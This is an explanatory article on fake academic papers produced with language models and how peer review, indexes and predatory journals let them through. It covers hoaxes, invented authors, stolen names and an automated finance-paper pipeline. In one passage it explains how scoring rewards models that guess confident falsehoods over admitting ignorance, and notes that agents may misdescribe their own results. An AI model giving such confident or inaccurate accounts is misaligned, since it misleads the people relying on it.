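# Fake academic papers written by language models, and peer review in the social sciences

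## How social science papers are screened, and what counts as a fake one

Academic journals use peer review to decide what to publish. An editor asks other specialists to read a submitted manuscript and considers their advice before accepting or rejecting it. In economics, political science, sociology, management and neighbouring fields, peer-reviewed papers count towards jobs, promotion and grants, and journalists and officials give them more weight than unreviewed work. Reviewers largely trust the author's description of a study, assuming that the survey took place, that the interviewees exist and that the works in the reference list are real.

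Large language models (LLMs) are programs trained on large amounts of text that write by predicting what comes next. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone has been able to use one to produce a fluent academic text within minutes. AI agents, language models that carry out many steps by themselves, can now also fetch data, run statistical code and write up the result. Some of the resulting papers are frauds, some are accurate but add nothing new, and some are good research that the author finished faster. Editors have to sort them using procedures developed when even a bad paper took weeks of work.

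### From submission to publication

One author usually submits a manuscript through a website, entering names, affiliations and declarations in a form. A managing editor or an assistant checks that the files are complete and follow the journal's rules. Many journals also run software that compares the text with published work to find copying. The software cannot detect invented data, and newly generated prose rarely matches anything in its database.

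Staff also look for conflicts of interest. *Mid-Year Report to the Executive Council of the Midwest Political Science Association*, by Berinsky and Reiter (2025), the editors of the American Journal of Political Science (AJPS), records 138 conflicts between authors and editors at AJPS, one of the field's leading journals, from January to early September 2025. Authors had declared 51, and the editorial team spotted the other 87. Editors are good at this because they know their own colleagues, co-authors and former students, but they have no such knowledge of a stranger from an unfamiliar institution.

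An editor then decides whether to send the manuscript to reviewers. AJPS editors made 881 first decisions in those months, and 54% were desk rejections, meaning that an editor turned the manuscript down without review. These took four days on average. The American Political Science Review (APSR) received a record 1,711 submissions in 2024, and at least two members of its team read each manuscript at this stage, according to its editorial report (American Political Science Review 2025). An editor reading at the desk can tell whether the question matters, whether the design could answer it and whether the conclusions go beyond the results. But the editor doesn't see the data, and a competent paper on a familiar dataset gives little reason for suspicion.

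Manuscripts that pass this stage go to outside reviewers. AJPS requires two reviews to reject a paper and three to invite a revision. APSR used to seek three and now seeks at least two, a change its *Notes from the Editors* listed among measures to increase efficiency. The reviewers are volunteers, and Verma (2026) wrote in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the work. Reviewers are also hard to find. AJPS sent 2,400 invitations in eight months, and just over half of the invitations sent by APSR's previous editors succeeded.

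A good reviewer can find a flawed comparison, a missing control variable or an earlier article that already made the argument. But reviewers often disagree with each other and often miss serious errors, according to a survey of peer review's known weaknesses in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). Looking for fraud is a different job. *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing*, an opinion article in Times Higher Education, said that editors and reviewers have the skill to assess scientific quality, not to detect machine-made fakes.

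Editors may not act even when a reviewer suspects that a language model wrote a paper. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, Munger (December 2026) described three review requests from reputable journals over two months, each for a manuscript that Munger judged to be largely or substantially AI-generated. All three journals required authors to disclose AI use, but each disclosure was missing or incomplete. Munger wrote to the editors, who replied that they would take no action, though Munger could raise the concern in a critical review. Munger judged the manuscripts by their style, so the episode is better evidence about how editors respond than about how many such papers there are.

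AJPS accepted no manuscript at the first decision. The best outcome was an invitation to revise and resubmit, which 9% received. Editors then accepted 78% of first revisions and rejected 8%. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Latest Crisis* (2024), on published articles that still contained obvious traces of a chatbot, pointed out that editors and reviewers of a revised paper may look only at the passages they asked the author to change. Text that an author adds elsewhere during revision, or after acceptance, may go unread.

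Some journals also check whether a paper's results can be reproduced. After conditional acceptance, APSR runs the author's code to see whether it reproduces the tables and figures, and verifies formal models. This catches a table that the code does not produce, but it would not catch made-up data, because the code would still reproduce the results reported from that data.

### Why social science is exposed

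Much of the evidence in these fields exists in a single copy held by the author. Interviewers promise anonymity, so they cannot share transcripts. Field notes stay in notebooks, and companies lend data on condition that nobody else sees it. Reviewers therefore rarely see raw survey files, recordings or notes, and work from the author's summary. Repeating the study is often impossible too. For example, nobody can go back and interview officials in the week before a past election.

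This sort of fabrication is older than language models. In 2012 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a well-known article on dishonesty that included a field experiment at a car insurance company. Years later Data Colada, a blog on research methods, reported that the data were fabricated, and its post *Clusterfake* recounts the finding. Outsiders found the problem after peer review had missed it.

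Among theoretical papers, conceptual articles are harder to check than formal models, whose algebra a reader can verify line by line. An article that proposes a new way to think about legitimacy or organisational identity, for example, makes no prediction that could fail and reports no measurement that somebody could repeat. Reviewers can ask whether it is coherent, engages with the right literature and seems interesting, but language models are good at producing text that looks coherent and well read.

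These problems matter more because editors are short of time. Editors of communication and political science journals who met in 2026 reported substantial growth in submissions and tired reviewers, according to Neyazi's account of their workshop. Not all of the growth is due to AI. AJPS received 530 manuscripts in 2000 and 1,185 in 2019, years before ChatGPT, and its 2024 total of 1,317 was only 11% above the 2019 figure. Submissions then rose from 4.0 per open day in 2024 to 4.7 in 2025. Part of that increase comes from counting only the days the journal was open, because it closed to submissions for a while during a change of editors. Had it stayed open, the rate would have been 4.3, still a record.

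### Fabricated, mass-produced and AI-assisted papers

A fabricated paper is one whose data, sources or authors were made up, whether by a person or a language model. It may report a survey that was never conducted, cite a work that does not exist (a fabricated reference), or name an author who is not a real person. Fabrication is not always deliberate. Inventing a survey is fraud, but a fabricated reference may come from an author who pasted in a chatbot's output without checking it. In either case, someone with access to the records could establish whether the material is real.

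Mass-produced papers are harder to judge. A person generates many of them from a template or an automated pipeline, often with real data, and each adds little or no knowledge. Every number in such a paper may be correct, but the problem is how the result was selected. Suppose a researcher tests 20 relationships, none of which exists, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Trying many analyses and reporting the ones that reach significance is p-hacking. Inventing a hypothesis to fit the result and presenting it as though it had come first is HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known). People did both long before AI, and a reader who sees only the finished paper cannot tell that 19 other tests failed.

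An economist who collects data, designs the analysis and has a language model debug the code or correct the English has done honest research, not produced a fake paper. Since mid-2025 AJPS has required authors to disclose any use of AI on any element of a manuscript or the research behind it. That rule applies to both the economist and someone who generated an entire paper in an afternoon, so it doesn't distinguish honest work from fake. AI-text detectors have the same limitation because they only estimate how much of a text a language model wrote. The distinction depends on whether the study happened, whether the sources exist and support the claims, and whether a person has checked the paper and will answer for it.

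### Why people submit them

Universities hire and promote partly on publication records, and a hiring committee can count articles much faster than it can read them. *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship* (Areo, 2018), written by the organisers of a 2018 hoax, repeats a rule of thumb that seven papers in seven years are enough for tenure at most major universities, though it adds that requirements vary. With numbers that small, one extra article can change a career.

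Journals also have financial incentives. Under the older model, libraries pay for subscriptions. Under author-paid open access, articles are free to read, and the author or the author's funder pays a fee once the journal accepts the article. Many respected journals work this way. But a publisher that earns money per accepted article loses income with each rejection, and so-called predatory publishers collect the fee while doing little or no reviewing. In 2013 John Bohannon, a correspondent for the journal *Science*, submitted fake scientific papers with glaring flaws to 304 fee-charging journals, and 60% accepted them. He sent none to subscription journals, so we can't tell from his results how much of the failure to blame on the fee.

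Paper mills are businesses that produce papers in bulk and sell authorship of them to researchers who need publications. Computing's *AI-enabled fakery has ‘infiltrated academic publishing’ say researchers* says publishers estimate that 2% of all submitted papers are fake, and that the true share is probably far higher in biology, medicine and computer science. There is no comparable figure for the social sciences. Investigators have caught many mill papers through "tortured phrases", the odd synonyms that result from disguising copied text, such as "creepy crawlies" for "insects". According to Gavi's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?*, low-quality mill papers, probably written with the help of AI, have already become a problem for preprint servers, which post papers before or without peer review. A journal editor interviewed for that article said that AI makes it easier to generate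 fake papers from scratch.

### Four earlier tests of the system

Hoaxers were testing academic screening decades before ChatGPT. In 1996 *Social Text*, a journal of cultural studies, published an article by the physicist Alan Sokal on the supposed political implications of quantum gravity. The article was a parody, and Sokal wrote in *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies* that any competent physics student should have realized this. The editors had not consulted a physicist. The hoax therefore showed that a group of editors would publish nonsense in a subject they did not know when they liked its conclusion, but it did not test what a specialist reviewer would have done. Sokal called the experiment "admittedly uncontrolled". He fabricated no evidence, and every work in the footnotes was real and every quotation accurate.

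SCIgen, from 2005, was the first of these cases in which a machine did the writing. Three MIT graduate students built a program that filled hand-written sentence patterns with computer science jargon, much like Mad Libs, as MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled scientific journals* explained. They submitted two of its papers to a conference they already thought poorly of. The organisers rejected one and accepted the other as a "non-reviewed" paper, meaning that no reviewer had approved it. Retellings tend to omit this detail, which MIT News reported in *Prank research paper makes the grade*. Other people later used the free program to pad their publication records, and publishers eventually retracted 122 SCIgen papers. Those papers were gibberish from the first paragraph, so the journals and conferences that printed them cannot have read them with any care.

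The "grievance studies" papers of 2017–18 went to ordinary reviewers. Peter Boghossian, James Lindsay and Helen Pluckrose wrote 20 papers in ten months and sent them to journals in gender studies and related fields, which they regarded as corrupt. By their own count in Areo, journals had accepted seven of the papers, and published four of those online, by the time the hoax was exposed. The best known reported observations of almost 10,000 dogs in the parks of Portland, Oregon. The dogs, the author "Helen Wilson" and her research institute were all invented. The journal *Gender, Place and Culture* published the paper and honoured it as one of twelve leading pieces in feminist geography. It asked the author to prove her identity only after a social media account had ridiculed the article and journalists had started looking for her.

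The project was weak evidence about particular disciplines. Critics pointed out that it had no control group, as Times Higher Education's *The ‘grievance studies’ hoaxers are back, but should we listen?* recalled, so nobody knows how journals in economics or psychology would have treated similar papers. A later analysis, *The Grievance Studies Affair Project* (2020), found that journals with higher impact factors, a measure of how often other articles cite them, were more likely to reject the hoaxes. It also found that the hoaxers learned from their reviewers, until it became harder to tell a hoax from a seriously written paper. Papers that claimed to rest on empirical data had a better chance of acceptance, it found. Invented data helped a paper because reviewers took the data on trust. Another hoax, in 2021, relied on an invented survey.

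*Chatting and Cheating*, by Cotton, Cotton and Shipway, appeared in the education journal *Innovations in Education and Teaching International* when ChatGPT had been public for only a few months. The article was about cheating with ChatGPT, and its discussion section disclosed that ChatGPT had written everything before that point except the sub-headings and references. The three academics had supplied the prompts and put the output in order. Four reviewers read the paper without being told, and none noticed, according to ZME Science; the authors later informed the editors. The result is limited because the article was a general discussion with no data, and the academics had chosen what went into it. They had also fixed its worst fault by replacing ChatGPT's references, which were all "plausible but entirely fictional", with real ones. The machine-written part of the manuscript still contains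 an error, dating ChatGPT to 2021, while the human-written part gives the correct date of November 2022.

### How language models and agents produce a paper

SCIgen worked from rules that people had written, whereas a language model learns patterns from text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the model to give high probability to the words that came next in an enormous body of writing, then train it to follow instructions and give useful answers. The model does not look anything up unless someone connects it to a search engine or a database.

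Citations follow a regular form: surnames, a year, a title in the style of the field, a journal, a volume and page numbers. A language model learns this form almost perfectly, but it can't work out from general patterns whether a particular reference exists. A famous article appears in the training text thousands of times, but an obscure one may appear once or not at all, and the model then invents a reference from parts that sound right.

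Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave this intuition a mathematical form ("hallucination" is the usual term for a confident falsehood from a model). They imagined using a language model to sort statements into valid and invalid, by calling a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that hardly ever produced false statements would be good at this sorting task. Where nothing distinguishes true statements from false ones except having seen them before, no sorter can do well, and so the model must also go wrong when it writes. Their central result is

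generative error rate ≳ 2 × misclassification rate,

where ≳ means "at least, apart from correction terms" that are small in the cases of interest. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays they derived a simpler bound: the hallucination rate is at least roughly the fraction of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model fresh from its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if its training text contained no errors at all. References to little-cited articles are facts of much the same kind.

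Later training reduces these errors without removing them, and Kalai and colleagues partly blame how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. On one test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini because it answered nearly everything, although more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by declining to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) made the same argument for general readers and acknowledged that ChatGPT still hallucinates. A model with a search tool can find real references, and an author who looks up each one will catch those that do not exist.

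Agents changed the numbers in a paper more than the prose. A chatbot without tools can only write a regression table (a regression estimates how one quantity varies with others) the way it writes a reference, by predicting what one usually looks like. An agent works in a loop. The model writes a command, a computer runs it, and the output goes back into the text the model uses to predict its next step. An agent can therefore download a public dataset, estimate the regression, use error messages to fix its code, and copy the real coefficients into a table. The results can still be wrong, and the agent may describe them inaccurately. But the data exist and the code runs, so such a paper can pass the reproducibility check that a journal like APSR makes before publication.

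A paper can pass screening even if its finding is pure chance. A researcher used to need days or weeks to run 20 regressions by hand and write a theory around the one that worked, which put some limit on how often anyone did it. An agent can run thousands and draft a separate paper around each significant result. The three grievance studies hoaxers worked for ten months and averaged about one paper every thirteen days.

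## Fake papers on Google Scholar and in imitation journals

Answers from early versions of ChatGPT often included a note that the model's training text stopped at a certain date. Some people pasted these answers into papers without removing the note, which gave researchers an easy way to find machine-written text. In *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, Haider, Söderström and colleagues (2024) searched Google Scholar for two such phrases, "as of my last knowledge update" and "I don't have access to real-time data", and found 227 papers containing at least one of them.

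A match doesn't prove misconduct, since an article about chatbots may quote one. The four researchers read the papers together, checking how the matching text fitted into each one and whether the author acknowledged the tool or presented everything as original research. They judged the use legitimate or declared in 88 papers and questionable in 139. They called the 139 papers "GPT-fabricated", by which they meant that the papers contained undisclosed chatbot text. They did not establish whether the data behind the papers were real.

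Most of the questionable papers (89) were in journals that the main citation databases, such as Scopus and Web of Science, do not cover. Another 19 were student papers and 12 were working papers. The remaining 19 were in indexed journals, which those databases do cover. An editor presumably handled each of these, but the chatbot's leftover sentence was still in the published paper.

Haider and colleagues classed 57% of the questionable papers as dealing with policy-relevant subjects that influence campaigns might exploit. The figure combines papers on computing (32), the environment (27) and health (20). Computing fits that description less well than the other two, and without it the share falls to 34%. Many of the papers had also spread. The researchers searched for exact titles and found the 20 health papers at 46 web addresses and the 27 environmental papers at 56. ResearchGate, a networking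 site where academics post their work, held the most copies, which a journal can't remove by retracting the article.

The researchers warned of "evidence hacking", the "strategic and coordinated malicious manipulation of society's evidence base". People who deny climate change or oppose vaccines already cite poor or fraudulent studies. With a chatbot they could produce many more, and journalists, patients and politicians would find them listed next to real research. Retraction might backfire, because it can feed the belief that someone is suppressing the truth. Haider and colleagues showed that such manipulation is possible, but they did not report a campaign that had done it. The papers in their sample seem more likely to be hasty work, because they still contained the chatbot's disclaimer, which a competent propagandist would have deleted.

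The same search would find few of today's fake papers. Anyone who reads a manuscript before submitting it can remove the phrase. The wording was also typical of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Current chatbots and agents can look things up, so they are less likely to write it. Haider and colleagues said they deliberately studied papers that were easy to recognise. Their 139 papers are therefore a minimum for that period, and we can't use them to estimate the share of all papers that were fake.

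### Invented researchers

Another leftover, the made-up name, is harder to notice because it looks ordinary. A language model asked to make up a scientist tends to produce one of a few likely names. In *The Ghost Couple* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung used these names to trace fake authors. Both work at Samsung's AI centre in Warsaw, and Chung is also at the University of Warsaw.

They first asked several versions of the models behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to invent experts, using 30 prompts for each kind of request. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, gave the name Elena Vasquez in about two thirds of its answers. When the prompts asked for two people, it paired her with Marcus Chen 23% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the name Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers. The percentages are rough because each comes from only 30 prompts, but names drawn at random from thousands would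 hardly ever produce the same pair twice. Newer versions of Claude produced Vasquez much less often.

Brzozowski and Chung then searched academic databases for the names and found 436 publication records on ResearchGate. The number of pages there that combined the invented researchers' surnames rose to 62 in April 2026, while the number combining six ordinary surnames stayed between 2 and 11 a month. One profile listed 35 papers with no citations, on subjects from oil refineries to farming advice. One of these papers, about linking farmers to markets, named Elena Vasquez and Aris Thorne as co-authors, although the two names come from different companies' models.

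The largest group was on Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. Maiberg (2026) explained in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* that anyone with a free account can upload a file there and receive a DOI, the permanent identifier that journals also use for their articles. Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo for two journal titles that had appeared alongside the invented authors, the *Journal of Functional Materials* and the *Journal of Computer Engineering*. Neither title appears in Crossref, the main registry of publishers' DOIs. Both have websites that list supposedly official serial numbers, one of which belongs to a genuine Chinese journal of materials science.

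The search found 1,655 suspect records. Their stated publication dates run from 2020 to 2023, but the registry's timestamps show that 99% of the DOIs were created in March and April 2026, at about 25 a day. This mismatch is better evidence of fraud than any name, because uploaders can choose the publication date but cannot change the timestamp, and there are real people called Elena Vasquez. Hers is the most frequent name, but it appears on only 77 of the records, and none of the other frequent names had stood out in the tests of the models. Brzozowski and Chung infer from the false dates and journals that the other authors are invented too, but concede that they may have included some real researchers by mistake.

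The count comes from two journal titles, so it describes one operation, not Zenodo as a whole. Nobody has established who runs the operation. The websites previously issued DOIs that led nowhere, but similar papers uploaded to Zenodo get working ones. Semantic Scholar, another academic search engine, had indexed none of the records by May 2026. Brzozowski told Maiberg that tracing a name to a particular model could become less reliable as text containing these names enters the training data of all models.

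### Papers under real professors' names

Some journals have published fake papers under the names of real academics, which bring prestige that invented names do not. In 2026 Google Scholar alerted Alan Said, a computer science professor at the University of Gothenburg, to a new paper under his name that he had not written. "Intelligence Systems Supporting Sustainable Global Development" had appeared in the *American International Journal of Research and Innovation*. The title was plausible because Said does work on AI and sustainability.

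Times Higher Education included his case in an investigation published in November, *‘AI slop’ papers published under prominent academics’ names* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Machine Heart) retold the details in *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者，Hinton、李飞飞、LeCun、吴恩达等中招* (2026). When Said complained to the company that had registered the journal's web address, it replied that the article was gone, but the article was still online under another person's name. Two days later the name had changed again, giving the same text its third listed author.

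Said found two sister journals with the same editor-in-chief and editorial board. One had published dozens of papers under the names of well-known scholars, including the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Christopher Manning of Stanford and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Jure Leskovec, another Stanford computer scientist, told Times Higher Education that he had not written, submitted or authorised the paper under his name and had not known it existed. Kanakaraju Manupati, a postdoctoral researcher at Virginia Commonwealth University, was surprised to be listed on the editorial board. All three journals had registered their web addresses in 2026, but their sites displayed back issues from several years earlier.

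One of the journals charged $80 for a paper with up to four authors, and the other two charged $200 for papers with five or more authors from outside India. With fees that low, a journal needs many paying authors to make much money, and a list of famous contributors advertises it to them. Said worried that a new doctoral student would see his name and conclude that the journal was a good place to submit. Manning, who had already seen two other fake papers under his own name, wrote on X that the trick might even work. The three journals did not answer Times Higher Education's questions, and there is no evidence yet of how many customers the famous names attracted.

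In December 2023 the *Global International Journal of Innovative Research* published "Global Business Strategies in the Digital Age" falsely under the name of Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineering professor in Athens. The fake paper had a reference list but never cited it in the text, so for *False authorship* (2025) Spinellis downloaded the journal's 220 articles and ranked them by their number of in-text citations. Of the 53 articles with the fewest, at least 48 appeared to be mostly AI-generated. Ten articles from the other end of the ranking all seemed to be human work. He also ran five papers from each group through the AI-text detector Turnitin, which gave scores of 82% to 100% to those from the first group and below 20% to those from the second.

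Spinellis deliberately picked extreme cases, so the share he found, 48 out of 53, doesn't apply to the whole journal. His judgement also depended partly on style, and detectors make mistakes. But the evidence that the journal misused people's names is much stronger. Two of the listed authors had died years before their papers appeared, and others had wrong contact addresses.

The journal put the names of people at well-known universities on all of its first five articles, but the practice stopped by the time it had published 52 of its 220 articles. *Identity Theft in Academia* (Dominy, 2026) describes such papers as the journal's predominant group, but by Spinellis's count they make up at most about a quarter. Other papers came from authors whose contact details mostly worked, and more than a third of all the contact addresses belonged to Indonesian universities. The journal charged $500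 per article, and the authors got a publication for their CVs. Some of these papers were also AI-generated. One author told Spinellis that the editors may publish a ready-made article first and then invite somebody to put their name on it. The changing names on Said's paper would fit that practice, although the journal might also have changed them to evade a complaint.

The people whose names were used gain nothing and have to repair the damage. After Spinellis publicised the fake and wrote to other authors, the journal's site disappeared and later came back with only his article removed. According to Dominy, a digital health paper under the name of the cardiologist Eric Topol vanished within hours of his complaint in April 2026, along with the journal and its publisher, but he had more than a million followers. Zarnie Khadjesari, a health science professor whom the journal had listed as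 an editor without asking, then had to defend herself publicly against the suspicion that she had taken part. Spinellis pointed out that a junior academic applying for a job where nobody knows their work has less protection against such damage.

### Nonsense accepted for a fee

In late 2025, Pascual Diago, who studies mathematics education at the University of Valencia, tested the *Clinical Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology*, a pay-to-publish journal that had sent him an unsolicited invitation. He had ChatGPT write an absurd article claiming that mathematics lessons based on obstetric metaphors reduce birth anxiety by 13.7% and cause "mild cravings for prime numbers". He submitted it under a pseudonym, with meaningless graphs and references to authors such as "Cheatillo", and described the result in Retraction Watch's *Forget pickles and ice cream*.

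Nine days after Diago submitted the full text, the journal accepted it subject to minor changes. In its review, the journal called the manuscript "fairly written and interesting" and asked him to cite unrelated journals, including one on molecular liquids. Diago added invented references, highlighted random passages in yellow and sent back the otherwise unchanged text. The journal gave final acceptance within an hour, then sent an invoice for $2,949. He never paid, but the journal published the article with a DOI and kept asking for the money.

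The hoax tested only one journal, which Diago chose because he already distrusted it. A reader commented under his post that the journal's publisher had been on a well-known list of predatory publishers for about a decade. The hoax is therefore weak evidence about ordinary journals. The "review" seems to have been part of the sales process, since anyone who had read even the abstract would have rejected the paper.

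Such journals may be hard to detect automatically when they are new. Physics World's *Artificial intelligence could help detect ‘predatory’ journals* (2025) described an analysis of 15,000 journals. The dubious ones tended to publish unusually many articles, by authors who listed many affiliations and often cited themselves. A new journal with a few dozen papers under the names of Stanford professors might show none of these signs.

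### Published papers rewritten by AI

Fake authors also submit to journals that reject some papers. Seongjin Hong, an associate editor of a scientific journal and a professor at Chungnam National University in South Korea, wrote in Times Higher Education in August 2025 that he had handled more than 20 manuscripts that were AI rewrites of published studies. The structure, methods, figures and tables closely followed the originals, but the sentences were new. Software that checks for copied text therefore found only 2–5% overlap with earlier work, compared with the 10–15% typical of genuine manuscripts at his journal.

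Nearly all the manuscripts had one or two authors, with private email addresses and a well-known university as affiliation. Hong checked and found that these people did not exist. In one case a reviewer noticed that the author claimed to have collected environmental samples alone in a country that does not let foreign researchers do so. The journal rejected every manuscript that Hong identified. He thought these were easy to recognise because each copied a single paper, and that a text assembled from several sources would be much harder.

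Hong couldn't explain why anyone would do this, since a publication under a false name is no use on a CV. He wondered whether somebody was trying to flood journals with misleading science or test an AI program on editors. A later case suggests a more ordinary motive, which is to inflate citation counts. In The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations*, first published by Retraction Watch, the data scientist Elle O'Brien described finding a reworded copy of her paper on the preprint server SSRN. The copy listed six authors who did not exist and cited many works unrelated to its subject.

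O'Brien and her co-authors Grischa Liebel and Sebastian Baltes looked at who benefited from those references. One conference paper had 91 citations, all but four of them from preprint servers. Fifteen fake papers on SSRN cited it, and Liebel quickly found the originals they had been copied from. Such papers can use an invented author because the citations benefit the researchers in the reference list. The two researchers who gained the most citations both denied involvement and said they had asked SSRN to remove the papers. Liebel noted that somebody could also give a colleague fake citations to discredit them. SSRN has since removed all fifteen papers, but nobody has shown who uploaded them, and it is only a guess that Hong's manuscripts served the same purpose.

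### What search engines add

A fake paper on an obscure website can do more harm once Google Scholar lists it, because more readers can find it. Google Scholar collects papers automatically, and its rules for inclusion are mainly technical, so any author can upload a file and have it indexed. Haider and colleagues criticised the service for listing journal articles, student essays and questionable papers together, without letting users limit the results to peer-reviewed work. A reader who trusts most of the results has little reason to doubt any one of them.

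Google Scholar also links fake papers to the real people named on them. It matched the paper in Said's name to his profile, which is why he received the alert. A colleague of Spinellis found the fake in his name through Google Scholar and, going only by the title, asked him to summarise it for an MBA newsletter. When Spinellis searched for his surname and "business", the fake came first, with a link to a copy on Semantic Scholar that would remain even if the journal's site went offline.

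A DOI adds to the impression of quality, but it only identifies a document and does not mean anyone has reviewed it. Services that collect DOI records pass them on automatically. OpenAlex, a free index of research, listed Diago's nonsense article, according to a reader of his post.

Once a fake is in an index, other authors may cite it. At least eight articles from the journal that Spinellis studied have citations. A conference paper about migrant domestic workers in the Middle East, published by the established publisher Springer Nature, cites one of the AI-generated articles. Google Scholar tends to rank older and frequently cited work higher, so each citation can make the next one more likely. Manning asked Google Scholar to stop indexing the journals that used his name. Haider and colleagues wanted filters for peer-reviewed work and a public alternative to Google Scholar, while Spinellis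 proposed linking every DOI to an author with a verified identity.

### How much of this is social science

Most of these cases come from outside the social sciences. Haider and colleagues had no category for social science, so any social science papers in their sample are among the 60 classed as "others", unless they were counted under health, computing or the environment. The fake journals on Zenodo purportedly cover materials science and computer engineering, and the best-known victims of the journals Said found are AI researchers. Spinellis's case is closer to the social sciences. The fake paper under his name was about business strategy, and its publisher had eleven journals, including the *Journal of Social Science and Education Research*.

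A more direct example is a manuscript submitted to *Explorations in Economic History*, a specialist economics journal, which Koyama (2026) described in *The New Age of Academic Fraud*. The manuscript was about whether the growth of the textile industry had increased support for the radical left in the Ottoman elections of 1918. The question was sensible, and the statistical strategy for separating cause from coincidence was plausible. The Ottoman Empire held no elections that year, but Koyama was about to send the manuscript to experts on the empire before wondering whether it had.

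Koyama asked Claude to check the paper, and Claude pointed out that every regression controlled for distance to Petrograd, distance to Moscow and the percentage of Slavic speakers. Those variables make sense for the election to Russia's Constituent Assembly in late 1917. Someone had apparently moved a study of Russia to the Ottoman Empire and added parties and a voting system that never existed there. The paper may have started as a rewrite like those Hong received, but in this case changing the country made the evidence fictional. An editor who knew less about the period could easily have sent it out for review.

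## Hundreds of finance papers from one automated pipeline

Robert Novy-Marx of the University of Rochester and Mihail Velikov of Penn State, both finance professors, have produced hundreds of papers with a language model, openly and as a demonstration. Unlike the Ottoman manuscript, which analysed an election that never happened, these papers use real data and standard calculations, and the model supplied the theory afterwards. *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (Novy-Marx and Velikov, 2025) describes the method. It is a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulates economics papers before peer review. The *Journal of Economic Literature* published a revised version, *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (Novy-Marx and Velikov, 2026).

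Velikov studies anomalies, patterns in stock prices that accepted theories do not explain. According to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*, the two were searching company accounts for new anomalies, and Velikov had built a website that turned each result into a standard report. The reports looked like published papers, except that they didn't explain why the anomaly existed. In late 2023, it occurred to Velikov that language models might be good at making up the explanations.

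To test for an anomaly, a researcher takes a number from company accounts (a "signal"), ranks stocks by it, and calculates what an investor would have earned by buying the stocks at one end of the ranking and betting against those at the other. The t-statistic compares the average return with its statistical noise. If it is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the result is significant at the 5% level. Because these tests hardly change from paper to paper, a computer can run them all and lay out the tables.

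### From 31,460 signals to 95

Novy-Marx and Velikov started with 31,460 signals, which could be generated without a reason to think that any particular one mattered. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) describes the method for an earlier search with identical counts. It starts with 242 items, nearly all from company accounts. Dividing each item, and its change since the previous year, by each of 65 items suitable as denominators gives 242 × 65 × 2 = 31,460 signals.

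Removing duplicates left 29,315 signals. Novy-Marx and Velikov then dropped signals that covered too few stocks, stopped before December 2023 or had less than 30 years of monthly data. The remaining 17,074 went through six tests, and a signal had to pass each one to reach the next.

| Test | Signals left | Share of 17,074 |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks sorted into ten groups, each stock counting equally | 7,102 | 41.6% |
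| Stocks sorted into five groups | 1,249 | 7.3% |
| Group boundaries set by New York Stock Exchange companies | 808 | 4.7% |
| Larger companies count for more | 640 | 3.7% |
| Adjusted for six well-known return patterns | 183 | 1.1% |
| Adjusted for the most similar published anomalies | 96 | 0.6% |

The third and fourth tests remove results that depend on tiny companies, whose shares are hard to trade in quantity. The last two check whether a signal adds anything to what researchers already knew. For the final test, Novy-Marx and Velikov used their own "Assaying Anomalies" protocol, which compares a signal with more than 200 published anomalies. The protocol also produces a PDF report of the results, which became the source material for the papers.

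The working paper reports 96 surviving signals and the journal article reports 95. Neither the working paper nor the journal's abstract explains the difference. The working paper's appendix lists the generated papers under a fictitious author, "I. M. Harking", and labels them 2024a, 2024b and so on, but the list has only 95 entries and no 2024ap. One signal therefore seems to have dropped out between the last filter and the list, and the journal version probably corrected the count.

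Many of the 95 signals on the same list are similar. In 37 of them, the numerator is the change in a company's common stock, and in another 22 it is the change in the long-term debt the company issued. Within each group, the signals differ only in what Novy-Marx and Velikov divided by, such as total assets, sales or rent. Articles from 2008 and 1999 that Chen and colleagues cite had already linked share issuance and debt issuance to stock returns. Each signal passed a test against the most similar published signals, so it may add something, but 59 papers on these signals would contain far fewer than 59 ideas.

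### Names and theories to order

Novy-Marx and Velikov had GPT-3.5 Turbo invent a name for each signal, a ratio of two accounting items. It called the ratio of current assets to operating profit "Operating Liquidity Margin". They described the names as descriptive and creative, but some in their list are wrong. "Inventory Efficiency Ratio" is the change in common stock divided by the cost of goods sold, which doesn't measure inventory. "Inventory Adjusted Cash Flow" is the change in common stock divided by receivables, the money that customers owe, and includes neither inventory nor cash flow. The instructions for writing the introduction used the signal's invented name, so a wrong name could also have affected the theory.

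Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote the text of the working paper's examples. For each signal, it wrote an introduction of about 1,100 words with a motivation, a hypothesis, a summary of the results and a comparison with earlier research, including citations. It also wrote the data section and conclusion. A script put the text and tables into a standard layout and made the PDF. Novy-Marx and Velikov ran this process three times per signal, producing 288 papers. The three papers on each signal gave different explanations for the same results.

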